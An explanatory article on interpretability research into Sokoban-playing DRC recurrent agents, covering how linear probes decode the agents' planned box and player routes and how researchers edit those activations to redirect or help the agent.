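# Redirecting Sokoban-playing recurrent networks by editing their internal plans

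## The puzzle, the network and the method of editing activations

Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agents are small neural networks that learn by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Researchers at DeepMind introduced them in 2019. Two groups later studied the inner workings of trained DRC agents. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Bush, Chung and colleagues, working mainly at the University of Cambridge, published *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Both groups found numbers inside the network, arranged like the board, that correspond to the routes the agent is about to take. They then overwrote these numbers during play and recorded whether the agent's behaviour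 changed to match the edits.

Nobody programmed the agents to plan, and they have no built-in simulation of the game. The experiments therefore test whether planning can arise from ordinary training and whether people can read and change a network's plan.

### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Sokoban is played on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and must push every box onto a target. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, neither the player nor the box moves.

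The player can push boxes but cannot pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Other mistakes take longer to notice. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target can block the only passage a second box could use, and the player may not discover this until twenty moves later. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, a result that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) credit to Joseph Culberson in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. This means that a quick method for solving levels of every size would also give a quick method for every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method.

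Both groups use the Boxoban levels, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, generated by computer and released alongside the first DRC agents. Every level has four boxes and four targets on a 10x10 grid. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves a playable area of 8x8 squares. The levels come in three sets:

- The unfiltered set contains 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, taken straight from the level generator.
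- The medium set contains 450,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC network without memory between moves, which solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels, and kept only newly generated levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts.
- The hard set contains 3,332 levels. These are medium levels that defeated a larger DRC network ten times, after training on a mixture of the two easier sets.

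"Hard" therefore means hard for an earlier network of the same family, which may not match what people find hard. The unfiltered set also contains an occasional difficult level.

An agent earns +10 for solving a level and +1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target. It also receives a small penalty at each step, which is 0.1 in FAR.AI's version, while Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues give it as 0.01. Under FAR.AI's rewards, a 30-step solution, the median length for the unfiltered training levels, is worth 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points if no box leaves its target. All three groups also discount future reward by a factor of 0.97 per step, so the +10 is worth only about 4 points when it is thirty steps away. The step penalty and the discounting both give the agent a reason to finish quickly, and any move that does not help to solve the level reduces its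 return.

### The DRC(3,3) network

A recurrent network carries numbers from one moment to the next as memory. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a standard type. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a stack of grids updated by convolution, the operation that image-recognition networks use. A DRC(D,N) network stacks D ConvLSTM layers and runs the stack N times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and each move in the game is called a step. Both groups concentrate on DRC(3,3), which runs three layers for three ticks and so performs nine layer updates in sequence per step.

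Before the first tick, a convolutional encoder turns the picture of the board into 32 grids of numbers. Every ConvLSTM layer receives this encoding at every tick. Each layer also keeps two sets of activations, the hidden state *h* and the cell state *c*, with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one activation per board square, so on a 10x10 board the three layers together hold 19,200 activations.

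At each tick a layer computes four intermediate quantities, called gates, and uses them to update its two states. In the notation of FAR.AI's 2025 paper, with the repeated part of the formula written once, layer *d* at tick *n* computes

$$z_k = W_{ke} * e_t + W_{kh_1} * h_{d-1}^{n} + W_{kh_2} * h_{d}^{n-1} + b_k \quad \text{for } k \in \{i, j, f, o\}$$

$$i = \tanh(z_i), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f), \quad o = \tanh(z_o)$$

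$$c_d^{n} = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot j$$

$$h_d^{n} = o \odot \tanh(c_d^{n})$$

Here *e* is the encoded board at step *t*. The term with subscript *d*−1 is the hidden state of the layer below in the same tick, and the term with superscript *n*−1 is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick. Each layer has its own learned convolution filters *W* and learned constants *b*. The asterisk stands for convolution and the circled dot for multiplication element by element. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1.

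*i* is the new content and *j* sets how much of it enters the cell state. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the output gate *o* sets how the result passes into the hidden state. The original design by Guez and colleagues used σ for the output gate, but FAR.AI's network uses tanh, so its output gate can reverse the sign of a number as well as shrink it.

The first layer has no layer below it, so it receives the third layer's hidden state from the previous tick, which lets the results of one pass shape the next. The network also has a shortcut called pool-and-inject. For each channel, it takes the average and the maximum over the whole board, mixes them with learned weights, and feeds the result to every square at the next tick. Another input grid, with ones around the edge and zeros inside, marks where the board ends. These additions help only a little. When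 Guez and colleagues removed pool-and-inject, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. Without the link from the last layer to the first, results varied more between training runs and final performance was slightly lower.

After the third tick, the output layers flatten the third layer's hidden state into one long list and pass it through 256 hidden units. They then produce a score for each possible move and a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come. In FAR.AI's network, the output layers hold about 0.8 million of the 1.29 million parameters, so most of the parameters are outside the recurrent part that the experiments edit.

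Using 3x3 convolutions makes square-by-square editing possible. Such a convolution computes the new number at a square from the old numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Padding at the edges keeps the grid the same size, so each position in the state corresponds to one place on the board through every layer and tick. A channel can be shifted relative to the board, but the shift is the same at every square because the weights are the same. In FAR.AI's network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that channels were shifted by a square or two, and they corrected for this before interpreting them.

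Convolution also limits how fast information travels, because a single 3x3 convolution lets a number at one square affect only the adjacent squares. A signal therefore needs many updates to cross the board, and nine updates in a row let it travel up to nine squares per step. Pool-and-inject crosses the board at once, but it delivers only a summary without locations. The encoder's filters also widen the view, and in FAR.AI's network each gate draws on a 9x9 window of the board picture. Neither is enough to connect a box to a distant target along a winding corridor. A network of this kind can do that by extending a route a little with each update, starting from where the previous one ended.

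### Training without a model, and the suspicion of planning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A model-based agent also has an explicit model of its environment that predicts the result of each action. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns such a model and runs a tree search over it before every move. DRC agents are model-free. Their designers gave them no simulator of Sokoban and no search procedure, and did not train them to predict the next state of the board.

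This rules out planning under many definitions, which require using a model to look ahead. Guez and colleagues instead asked whether an agent behaves like a planner, and they looked for three signs that it does.

DRC(3,3) generalised well to unfamiliar levels. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of unseen unfiltered levels. Networks with planning structure built into their design solved fewer of the same levels: 84% for an agent that rolls out imagined futures (I2A), 57% for one shaped like a search tree (ATreeC) and 56% for one that mirrors a classical planning algorithm (VIN). DRC(3,3)'s performance also fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes after training on four.

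They also expected a planner to learn from little data. When training used only 10,000 different levels, the gap between performance on those levels and on new ones was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for a DRC network with one layer and one tick. The remaining sign of planning was that extra computation improved performance. The agents solved about 5% more medium levels when the researchers made them wait a few steps before the first move.

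This evidence is suggestive, but the solve rate is the weakest part of it, because a large image-recognition network (a ResNet) with no memory between moves reached 96% on the same unfiltered levels. The gain from waiting is stronger evidence, because the board does not change during the wait and any benefit must come from computation inside the network. Still, Bush and colleagues point out that complicated learned rules of thumb could produce planning-like behaviour. Observing more games would not settle this, so both later groups examined the activations.

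### The two agents

The Cambridge and FAR.AI agents share the DRC(3,3) design, the 900,000 unfiltered training levels and the IMPALA learning algorithm. But they differ in several ways that affect how well results from one apply to the other.

| | Cambridge agent | FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8x8 grid of symbols, without the outer wall | 10x10 colour image, one pixel per square |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
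| Available actions | four moves, or standing still | four moves |
| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Unseen unfiltered levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The symbolic input marks each square as a wall, an empty square, a box, the agent, a box on a target, the agent on a target, or an empty target. The colour image shows the same information using one coloured pixel per square. The agents differ more in their training, as FAR.AI's agent played about eight times as many steps. Even so, it solves only 76.6% of the medium validation levels, leaving many on which better planning would help.

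FAR.AI's agent has 1,285,125 parameters. Guez and colleagues list about two million for the same design. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Guez's team confirmed in correspondence that the two networks are similar in size and that some of the published counts were typos.

A result that appears in both agents is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But the agents are not fully independent tests, because they share a design and levels, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author on both teams' papers.

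### Linear probes and interventions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one stated property from a network's activations. Suppose *g* is the list of 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds at one square. For each possible answer *k*, the probe has a list of 32 weights, *w* with subscript *k*, and computes a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Bush and colleagues use five possible answers, so that a probe for a single square has just 160 weights. The properties of interest concern what the agent will later do at that square, and the researchers obtain the correct answers by letting the game run to its end and looking back.

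An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Every layer receives the encoded board at every tick, so a probe may predict moves from the positions of boxes and walls even if the network chooses its moves in some other way. To measure how much of a probe's success could arise like this, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw board alone. This comparison helps, but the network might still compute a forecast of its own moves as a by-product that has no effect on what it does next.

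Taufeeque and colleagues, following earlier work by Kenneth Li and others, conclude that a researcher has to change the activations so that the probe's output changes, and then observe whether the behaviour changes accordingly. This is an intervention. The probe itself supplies a way to do it, since adding its weights for answer *k* to the activations gives

$$w_k \cdot (g + w_k) = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

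The edit always raises the score for that answer by the squared length of the weight list. If the answer is "a box will leave this square to the right", the edit writes that statement into the network's state at that square. An agent that relies on the statement should then push the box right. If the probe found only a by-product that the agent doesn't use, the agent should carry on as before.

Other interventions need no probe. A researcher can overwrite a single channel, alter the convolution filters, or replace part of the network's state with its average value to remove its contribution. Taufeeque and colleagues used the last method at the first tick of every step to find out which parts of the gate equations matter in FAR.AI's network. Averaging out the forget gate lowered the solve rate by 2.7%, and averaging out the cell state from the previous tick lowered it by 21.3%. Averaging out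 *i*, *j*, *o* or the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. Most of the information the network carries from one step to the next therefore passes through the hidden state, and FAR.AI's later edits mostly target it.

Any large enough change to the activations can disrupt an agent, so a change in behaviour is evidence only if it is the specific change that the edit should produce. Bush and colleagues check this by repeating their edits with random lists of weights, scaled to a similar length. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the other layers and the neighbouring squares still hold the original information. The next tick mixes that information back in, so the agent may return to its old route even if it normally uses the edited activations to choose its route.

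## Reading the planned routes out of the network

Before they could edit a plan, Bush and colleagues had to find out how the agent stores it. They guessed that it stores a separate entry for each square, because what happens next on a Sokoban square depends on the squares around it, and every layer of the network preserves the layout of the board. They trained linear probes to read two labels that these entries might contain, one for the agent's movements and one for the boxes.

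### The two labels

Agent direction, which Bush and colleagues call "agent approach direction", labels a square with the direction of the agent's next step onto it (up, down, left or right). If there is no such step before the episode ends, the label is "never".

Box direction ("box push direction" in the paper) is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square. The label is again "never" if no such push happens before the episode ends.

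The paper is slightly inconsistent about agent direction. It equates the labels with the agent's directions of movement, but it also labels a square "left" if the agent enters it from the left, which would be a move to the right. The arrows in its figures match the direction of movement, so the example here uses that convention.

Take a board of three columns and three rows, with walls all around it and only one box:

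| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wall | wall | target |
| 2 | floor | box | floor |
| 3 | floor | floor | agent |

The agent cannot push the box up, because b1 is a wall. It has to walk round to a2, push the box right to c2, walk round again to c3 and push the box up onto the target. This takes seven moves: left, left, up, right, down, right, up. If the agent makes these moves, the labels are as follows.

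| Square | Agent direction at the start | After move 1 | After move 4 | Box direction at the start | After move 1 | After move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | never | never | never | never | never | never |
| a2 | up | up | never | never | never | never |
| b2 | right | right | never | right | right | never |
| c2 | up | up | up | up | up | up |
| a3 | left | left | never | never | never | never |
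| b3 | left | down | down | never | never | never |
| c3 | right | right | right | never | never | never |

The agent enters b3 twice, first by moving left and later by moving down. The label describes the agent's next entry, so it changes after the move left. On its fourth move, the agent pushes the box off b2. Both labels for b2 then become "never" because neither the agent nor a box will enter it again.

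The labels record what the agent goes on to do, which may not be the best solution. If the agent is about to push a box into a corner and lose the level, the correct labels describe that push.

The two labels agree on b2 and c2 because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. This is why Bush and colleagues paired the agent's entries with the boxes' exits. They also tried the reverse, and single-square probes predicted the agent's exits moderately less well than its entries, and the boxes' entries slightly less well than their exits. For FAR.AI's version of agent direction, Taufeeque and colleagues label a square with the direction in which the agent next leaves it, so a3 would have the label "up" at the start of the example.

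### Training and scoring the probes

Each layer has its own probes, which read the cell state after the third and last tick of a step. A 1x1 probe, the kind described earlier, reads a single square and has 160 weights. A 3x3 probe also reads the eight neighbouring squares, so it has 1,440 weights.

For training data, Bush and colleagues ran the finished agent for 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels, which produced about 106,600 board positions. They tested the probes on about 25,700 positions from 1,000 episodes on separate validation levels. Each position has 64 labelled squares, so the training data contain nearly seven million examples, and a probe with 160 weights can memorise few of them. They trained each probe five times from different random starting weights. They trained and tested the baseline probes the same way, but gave them only the symbols on the board.

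Accuracy would be a misleading score here. The agent never enters a wall, pushes boxes across only a small part of the board, and has fewer moves left as the episode goes on. Most squares therefore have the label "never", and a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right. The researchers used macro F1 instead, which gives all five labels equal weight. For each label *k*, precision *P* is the share of the probe's *k* answers that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of squares labelled *k* that the probe finds. The score is

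$$F1_k = \frac{2 P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} F1_k$$

Suppose 90 of 100 squares are labeled "never". A probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate. Its F1 is about 0.95 for "never" but zero for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is only 0.19.

The averages of the published scores for the five labels are:

| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
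|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent direction, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box direction, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1x1 baseline is a weak comparison because it receives only one of seven symbols and can learn only one fixed prediction for each. It never predicts "up", "down" or "left", and it predicts "right" on a small number of squares, probably those that hold a box. About 27% of those predictions are correct, close to the rate expected from guessing among four directions. The 3x3 baseline is a fairer comparison because it also receives the walls and boxes next to the square. It still scores far below a 1x1 probe on the cell state, which reads only one position. The cell state therefore contains information about future moves that a linear probe cannot get from the nearby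 board.

The scores also indicate where the agent keeps this information. If the entry for a square were spread over the neighbouring positions, a probe reading all nine positions should do much better than a probe reading one. Adding the neighbours raises the baseline scores by 0.24 and 0.27, but the scores on the cell state by only 0.01 to 0.08. Probes reading 5x5 and 7x7 patches also show small gains on the cell state compared with those on the board. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores its plan square by square, and they use 1x1 probes for most of their later experiments.

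This conclusion is approximate. In layers 1 and 3, the 3x3 probes close about half of the gap between the 1x1 score for box direction and a perfect score, so the neighbouring positions do contribute some information. The 3x3 probes also score more evenly across directions. In layer 1, the 1x1 probe scores 0.90 for boxes going left but only 0.80 for boxes going up, while the 3x3 probe scores about 0.92 for both. Some channels may be slightly offset from the squares they represent, as the channels in FAR.AI's network are, which would put part of a square's entry in a neighbouring position.

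Two further tests narrow down what the entries contain. In the first, probes had to predict only whether the agent would enter a square or push a box off it, not the direction. Scores rose only mildly on this easier task, so the agent appears to store directions as well as locations. In the second, probes received a layer's entire cell state and had to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes have 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1x1 probe, but did only somewhat better than probes that received the whole board.

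Bush and colleagues conclude from the second result that the plan is not a timed list of actions. The result only rules out a list that a linear probe can read, so the network could still store one in a more complex code. But the result fits a plan that works like a map with arrows, which shows where the agent will go and which way it will push boxes, but not which route comes first where several meet.

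### How a route grows

Applying a 1x1 probe at every position and drawing an arrow for each predicted direction shows the whole plan. The arrows usually join into continuous paths, and the box arrows tend to run from a particular box to a particular target. In many levels, the arrows show a complete solution very early in the episode. There can also be gaps, such as one missing arrow in an otherwise complete route.

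The researchers then followed the box arrows through the first steps of an episode, in some levels tick by tick. They left the agent's path out of these pictures because it often crosses itself, which makes it hard to tell why a new square was added. The box routes grow gradually from both ends.

In one level, the agent has to bring the bottom-right box to the top-right target. The pictures show the first layer's plan at the end of each of the first six steps. One piece of the route starts at the box and grows forward. Under the definition of box direction, its first arrow is on the box's square, and each later arrow is on the square the previous one points to. Another piece starts at the target and grows backward. No box will leave the target, so the target's label stays "never", and this piece begins on a neighbouring square with an arrow pointing into the target. The next arrow back is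 on the square from which the box would reach that neighbouring square. Over the following steps, the two pieces lengthen until they meet and the arrows lead from the box to the target.

In another level, the third layer shows the backward growth at a finer scale. A route extends from the lower-right target back to the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks. The agent makes its first move after the third tick, before its plan is complete.

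The network can also extend every unfinished route at once, because a convolution updates all squares together, whereas a standard planning program extends one position at a time. In one example, the routes to the two topmost targets both lengthen backward during the second tick. Growing a route from both ends takes about half as many updates as growing it from one end, if each end advances one square per update.

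Bush and colleagues compare this process to bidirectional search, which works forward from the starting position and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. Most planning agents in reinforcement learning only search forward, partly because it is often unclear which end states to search back from, but in Sokoban the targets are an obvious choice.

The evidence for these growth patterns is a set of selected pictures, five each of forward, backward and parallel growth, all from levels that the researchers built by hand to make the plans easy to see. The pictures show that the patterns occur, but the researchers do not count how often each one appears in ordinary levels. They also trained the probes on activations from the third tick of each step, so the probes' readings at the first two ticks are somewhat less certain. Taufeeque and colleagues later found firmer support in FAR.AI's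 agent, which has learned filters that extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. Some decoded routes are also replaced by others when they turn out to be impossible, which is relevant to the dispute over whether the agent searches.

### Fewer errors in box plans than in agent plans

Bush and colleagues compared the plans in all three layers on 18 boards, chosen so that at least one layer held a complete solution, and found far fewer mistakes on average in the box routes than in the agent's path. Mistakes in the agent's path were usually a few wrong arrows in a path of the right overall shape, and they tended to fall where the agent was walking without pushing a box. Nearly all mistakes disappeared later in the episode, so the researchers attribute them to unfinished planning.

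The probe scores also support this, since box direction scores higher than agent direction in every layer. FAR.AI's agent shows the same difference on the hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues gave their probes the hidden and cell states of all three layers at a square, 192 numbers in total, and left out the first five steps of each episode. The F1 score was 86.4% for box direction and 72.3% for agent direction. The levels, agent labels and scoring differ from those in the Cambridge study, so only the ordering of the two scores is comparable.

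Bush and colleagues infer from the errors on the example boards that the agent mainly plans routes for the boxes and then adds the walking those routes require. The scores alone do not prove this order, because walking is harder to predict anyway. The agent can often reach the same place by several equally short paths, and it may cross a square several times in different directions.

Two other networks that the researchers trained on Sokoban give more direct support, because in both the box routes take shape earlier in the computation than the agent's path. In a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and one tick per step, box direction is clearly readable in layers 6 to 8, and agent direction only in layers 8 and 9. In a ResNet with 24 blocks, 1x1 probes for box direction improve until about block 10, and those for agent direction until about block 16. The main DRC(3,3) agent shows no such sequence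 across its layers, possibly because they pass information round three times before each move.

### A first test in Mini PacMan

Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because both the board and the network's state are grids, and each move changes only a few adjacent squares. Bush and colleagues tested whether similar plans arise elsewhere by training another DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps on Mini PacMan, where it moves through a 13x13 maze, eating food while ghosts chase it. Each maze has four pills, and eating one lets the agent eat ghosts for the next 20 turns.

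Probes could barely read agent direction from this agent's cell state when the label covered the rest of the episode, as it did in Sokoban. After some experimentation, the researchers found that probes worked better when the label covered only the next 16 steps. A 1x1 probe accurately predicted whether the agent would visit a square, and a 3x3 probe added little. The 3x3 probe did much better than the 1x1 probe when the direction also had to be predicted. The agent may therefore store its upcoming squares one by one without directions, or it may store the directions but spread them over neighbouring positions; the researchers could not tell which.

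The decoded paths are continuous and develop gradually, as in Sokoban. But they often end at a pill or a ghost the agent can currently eat, so their length varies with the distance to it. The agent also changes large parts of its plan more readily than in Sokoban and appears to consider several plans at once. In their conference talk, Bush and colleagues describe this as forward planning with a changing horizon. A fixed window of 16 steps matches such plans only roughly, which may explain why the scores were fairly low.

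These results are much weaker than those for Sokoban. The researchers settled on the 16-step label after other attempts failed, and they call the findings very preliminary. They report no edits to the Mini PacMan agent's activations, so it is unknown whether that agent acts on the paths the probes decode.

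## Sending the agent and a box along a longer route

The probes can read a planned route from the cell state, but this does not show that the agent uses the route when it moves. Bush and colleagues tested this in small levels with two solutions, one short and one long. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. They wrote the beginning of the long route into the cell state and counted how often the agent then solved the level by that route.

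### How the edit works

Each edit adds one of a 1x1 probe's weight lists to the 32 numbers that a layer's cell state holds at one square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here (*x*, *y*) is the square's position and *k* is the answer that the researchers want the network to store there, such as "never" or "right". The vectors for redirecting the agent come from the agent-direction probes, and those for redirecting a box come from the box-direction probes.

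The edit raises the probe's score for *k* and also changes the score for every other answer *j* by the dot product of the weight lists for *j* and *k*, which may be positive or negative. These changes are the same at every square, but the original answer's lead over *k* varies, so at some squares the edit may be too weak to change even the probe's answer.

Because later ticks can restore the old route, the researchers repeat their edits from step to step, which also makes them stronger. Suppose the forget gates keep a fraction *r* of each number between one edit and the next. Ignoring any reaction of the gates to the change, the repeated edits approach a total of

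$$w_k (1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{w_k}{1 - r}$$

If half of each number survives, for example, the total is twice as large as a single edit.

In both kinds of level, the intervention has two parts:

- The "short-route" part adds the vector for "never" at the squares on the short route. The researchers repeat it at every step of the episode.
- The "directional" part adds the vector for one direction at the start of the long route. This is the first square that the agent would enter, or the starting square of the box. The researchers repeat it only until the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

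The directional part has to stop because the label describes the next move at a square, and the label is out of date once the agent has made that move.

### An Agent-Shortcut level

In the Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region of the board, and the agent can reach them by a short or a long path. The board below is a simplified illustration, not one of the published levels. It shows only the area between the agent and the boxes, which are beyond e1. The words in quotation marks are the edits.

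| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | "never" | "never" | "never" | way to the boxes |
| 2 | "down" | wall | wall | wall | floor |
| 3 | floor | floor | floor | floor | floor |

Without the edits, the agent moves right four times and reaches e1. The long path runs down the left side, along the bottom and up the right side, and takes eight moves.

The edits at b1, c1 and d1 encode that the agent will not enter those squares, and the edit at a2 encodes that the agent's next move onto that square will be downward. If the intervention works, the probe should then read "down" at a3, "right" from b3 to e3, and "up" at e2 and e1, and the agent should walk that path. The researchers edit only one square of the long path, so the network has to fill in the other seven.

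These seven squares matter most in a picture of the changed plan. The probe's reading at an edited square may change just because the researchers added the probe's weights there. A 1x1 probe reads one position at a time, so a new arrow at an unedited square must come from the network's own processing.

Bush and colleagues publish several pictures comparing the agent's decoded plans after four steps with and without the edits. With the edits, the plan follows the long path, and they conclude that the agent behaves differently because it has formed a different plan. The pictures only partly support this conclusion. After four steps, the agent may already have started along the long path, so the pictures do not establish that its plan changed before its behavior did.

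### A Box-Shortcut level

In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes start next to targets. The fourth does not, and the agent can push it to its target by a short or a long route. This illustration shows only the fourth box:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| 2 | floor | box, "right" | floor | floor | floor |
| 3 | floor | "never" | wall | floor | floor |
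| 4 | floor | "never" | wall | floor | floor |
| 5 | floor | target | floor | floor | floor |

In the short solution, the agent steps to b1 and pushes the box down three times, which takes four moves. On the long route, the agent pushes the box two squares right, three down and two left. It has to walk round to another side of the box twice to change direction, so this solution takes twelve moves.

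The edits encode that no box will leave b3 or b4, and that the next push off b2 will be to the right. If they work, the probe should also read "right" at c2, "down" at d2, d3 and d4, and "left" at d5 and c5. The target needs no edit because its label is "never" on either route.

The agent's route must also change, because it must first go to a2, left of the box, instead of b1, above it. The edits don't specify the agent's moves, so the network has to infer them from the new box route. This may be one reason the box edits fail more often than the agent edits.

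### Success rates by layer

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each type by hand. They made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting it, which gave 200 levels per type but still only 25 separate layouts. Rotation makes the test stricter because a detour that begins downward in one version begins left, up or right in others, so all four direction vectors have to work.

The researchers edited one layer at a time and counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route. An attempt failed if the agent stopped, wandered, or took the longer route but then got a box stuck. They repeated each test with five separately trained probes and, for comparison, with the random vectors of five untrained probes. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation across the five probes.

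| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent route, trained vectors | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 98.8% ± 0.0 |
| Agent route, random vectors | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box route, trained vectors | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 80.6% ± 2.4 |
| Box route, random vectors | 31.5% ± 13.9 | 30.9% ± 25.8 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

In layer 3, the trained vectors sent the agent along the longer path in all but two or three of the 200 levels, and the box along the longer route in about 161. The layer 3 box result is the clearest comparison in the table, since random vectors hardly ever sent the box that way. The layer 1 box result is the weakest, with a gap of only 25 percentage points between trained and random vectors.

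The small deviations for the trained vectors give little indication of how well the edits would work in other levels. They measure differences between probes, and five probes trained on the same data are likely to have similar weights. The uncertainty from having only 25 layouts is probably larger.

### Why random vectors sometimes work

In the Agent-Shortcut levels, random vectors succeeded about 30% of the time, though they should never succeed if the agent changes route only when the edit contains the right statement. Their success varied widely between sets. In layer 3, the mean was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random sets must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels, and the other four must have averaged less than 18%.

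Chance similarity to the trained vectors probably doesn't explain such a high rate. In 32 dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.18, so a random vector would usually change the probe's score by less than a fifth of the intended amount.

The design of the levels is a better explanation. The researchers add the same random vector to every square of the short route at every step, which may damage whatever the network stores there. Each level has only one other sensible route, so an agent that abandons the short one is likely to take the long one. A random edit can therefore succeed without representing where the agent will go.

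The vector for "never" may partly mean "wall", because every wall square in the probes' training data has the label "never". If it does, the edit changes the network's representation of the board, and the agent takes the long way because the network treats the short way as blocked. The detour would still be evidence that the network plans around obstacles, but the researchers would not have overwritten the plan directly.

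The much higher and steadier success of the trained vectors shows that their content matters, but not how much of the effect comes from steering the agent onto the long route and how much from disrupting the short one. A stricter comparison would be to write the trained vector for a wrong direction at the start of the long route. Bush and colleagues instead varied the two parts of the intervention separately.

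### Stronger edits and fewer edited squares

For these further tests, the researchers multiplied each vector by a strength α:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + \alpha\, w_k$$

The researchers also varied *p*, the number of squares edited along the long route, from zero to three. The main experiments used α = 1 and *p* = 1. With *p* = 0, only the "never" edits on the short route remain. With *p* = 3 in the Agent-Shortcut illustration, they would write "down" at a2 and a3 and "right" at b3.

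Success fell when α was too low or too high. Weak edits do not change the stored plan enough, while very strong ones push the activations outside the range the network produced during training. Editing extra squares on the long route helped when α was low and hurt when it was high.

If the agent changed course only because the edits disrupted it, extra edits on the long route should not help at any strength, because they would disrupt the route the agent is supposed to take.

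Bush and colleagues also tested the edits without the "never" marks, keeping only the directions on the long route. Success fell for both the agent and the box, but much more for the agent. The researchers suggest that the network plans the two kinds of route differently, and that the agent's path depends more on avoiding squares marked "never".

The difference may also come from the levels. In the Agent-Shortcut illustration, once the agent has stepped down to a2, it can turn back and reach e1 in five moves, while continuing takes seven. The direction edit has stopped by then, so nothing prevents the agent from returning to the short path. In the Box-Shortcut illustration, after the first push to the right, the agent needs ten more moves whether it continues or brings the box back. The move counts may differ in the published levels, but a single edited move is generally harder to reverse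 when it pushes a box than when it only moves the agent.

The high success rates for agent routes depend heavily on the "never" edits, whose effect is harder to interpret. Box routes have lower success rates but depend less on those edits, so they are better evidence that the agent follows the directions stored in its cell state.

### Edits that help the agent solve levels

The shortcut edits make the agent play worse, but Bush and colleagues also tried to improve its play in 200 "Cutoff" levels that it fails without help. They again designed 25 levels and made eight versions of each.

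Every Cutoff level has a corridor with a target on its entrance square. One box stands next to this target, and the agent starts one square away from the box. A second box and target are at the far end of the corridor. If the agent pushes the nearest box straight onto the nearest target, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can no longer reach the other one. The unedited agent makes this kind of mistake and solves none of the 200 levels. If the researchers make it wait a few steps before moving, it solves the vast majority, so the network can find the solution but starts to move too soon.

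Suppose the corridor runs upward and the first box stands directly below its entrance. The researchers tried three interventions:

- The "Agent-Only" intervention writes "up" at the entrance target, using the agent-direction vector. This states that the agent will step into the corridor.
- The "Box-Only" intervention writes "right" at the first box's starting square, using the box-direction vector. This states that the agent will push the box out of the way.
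- The "Agent-and-Box" intervention makes both edits.

They repeated the edits at every tick until the agent moved the first box, and counted any solution of the level as a success.

Like waiting, the interventions could lead the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed. In layer 2, the Agent-Only edits were highly successful, while the Box-Only edits did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the Box-Only edits were much more successful than the Agent-Only edits.

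It is particularly informative that the Agent-Only edits succeed, because they contain no instruction about the box. To solve the level, the network has to combine the edited plan for the agent to enter the corridor with the fact that a box on the entrance would block it. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects such conflicts in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. If so, an edit to the agent's path in layer 3 comes too late for the check, but the network can still change the box's route in that layer. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers did not trace the computation that would carry out the check.

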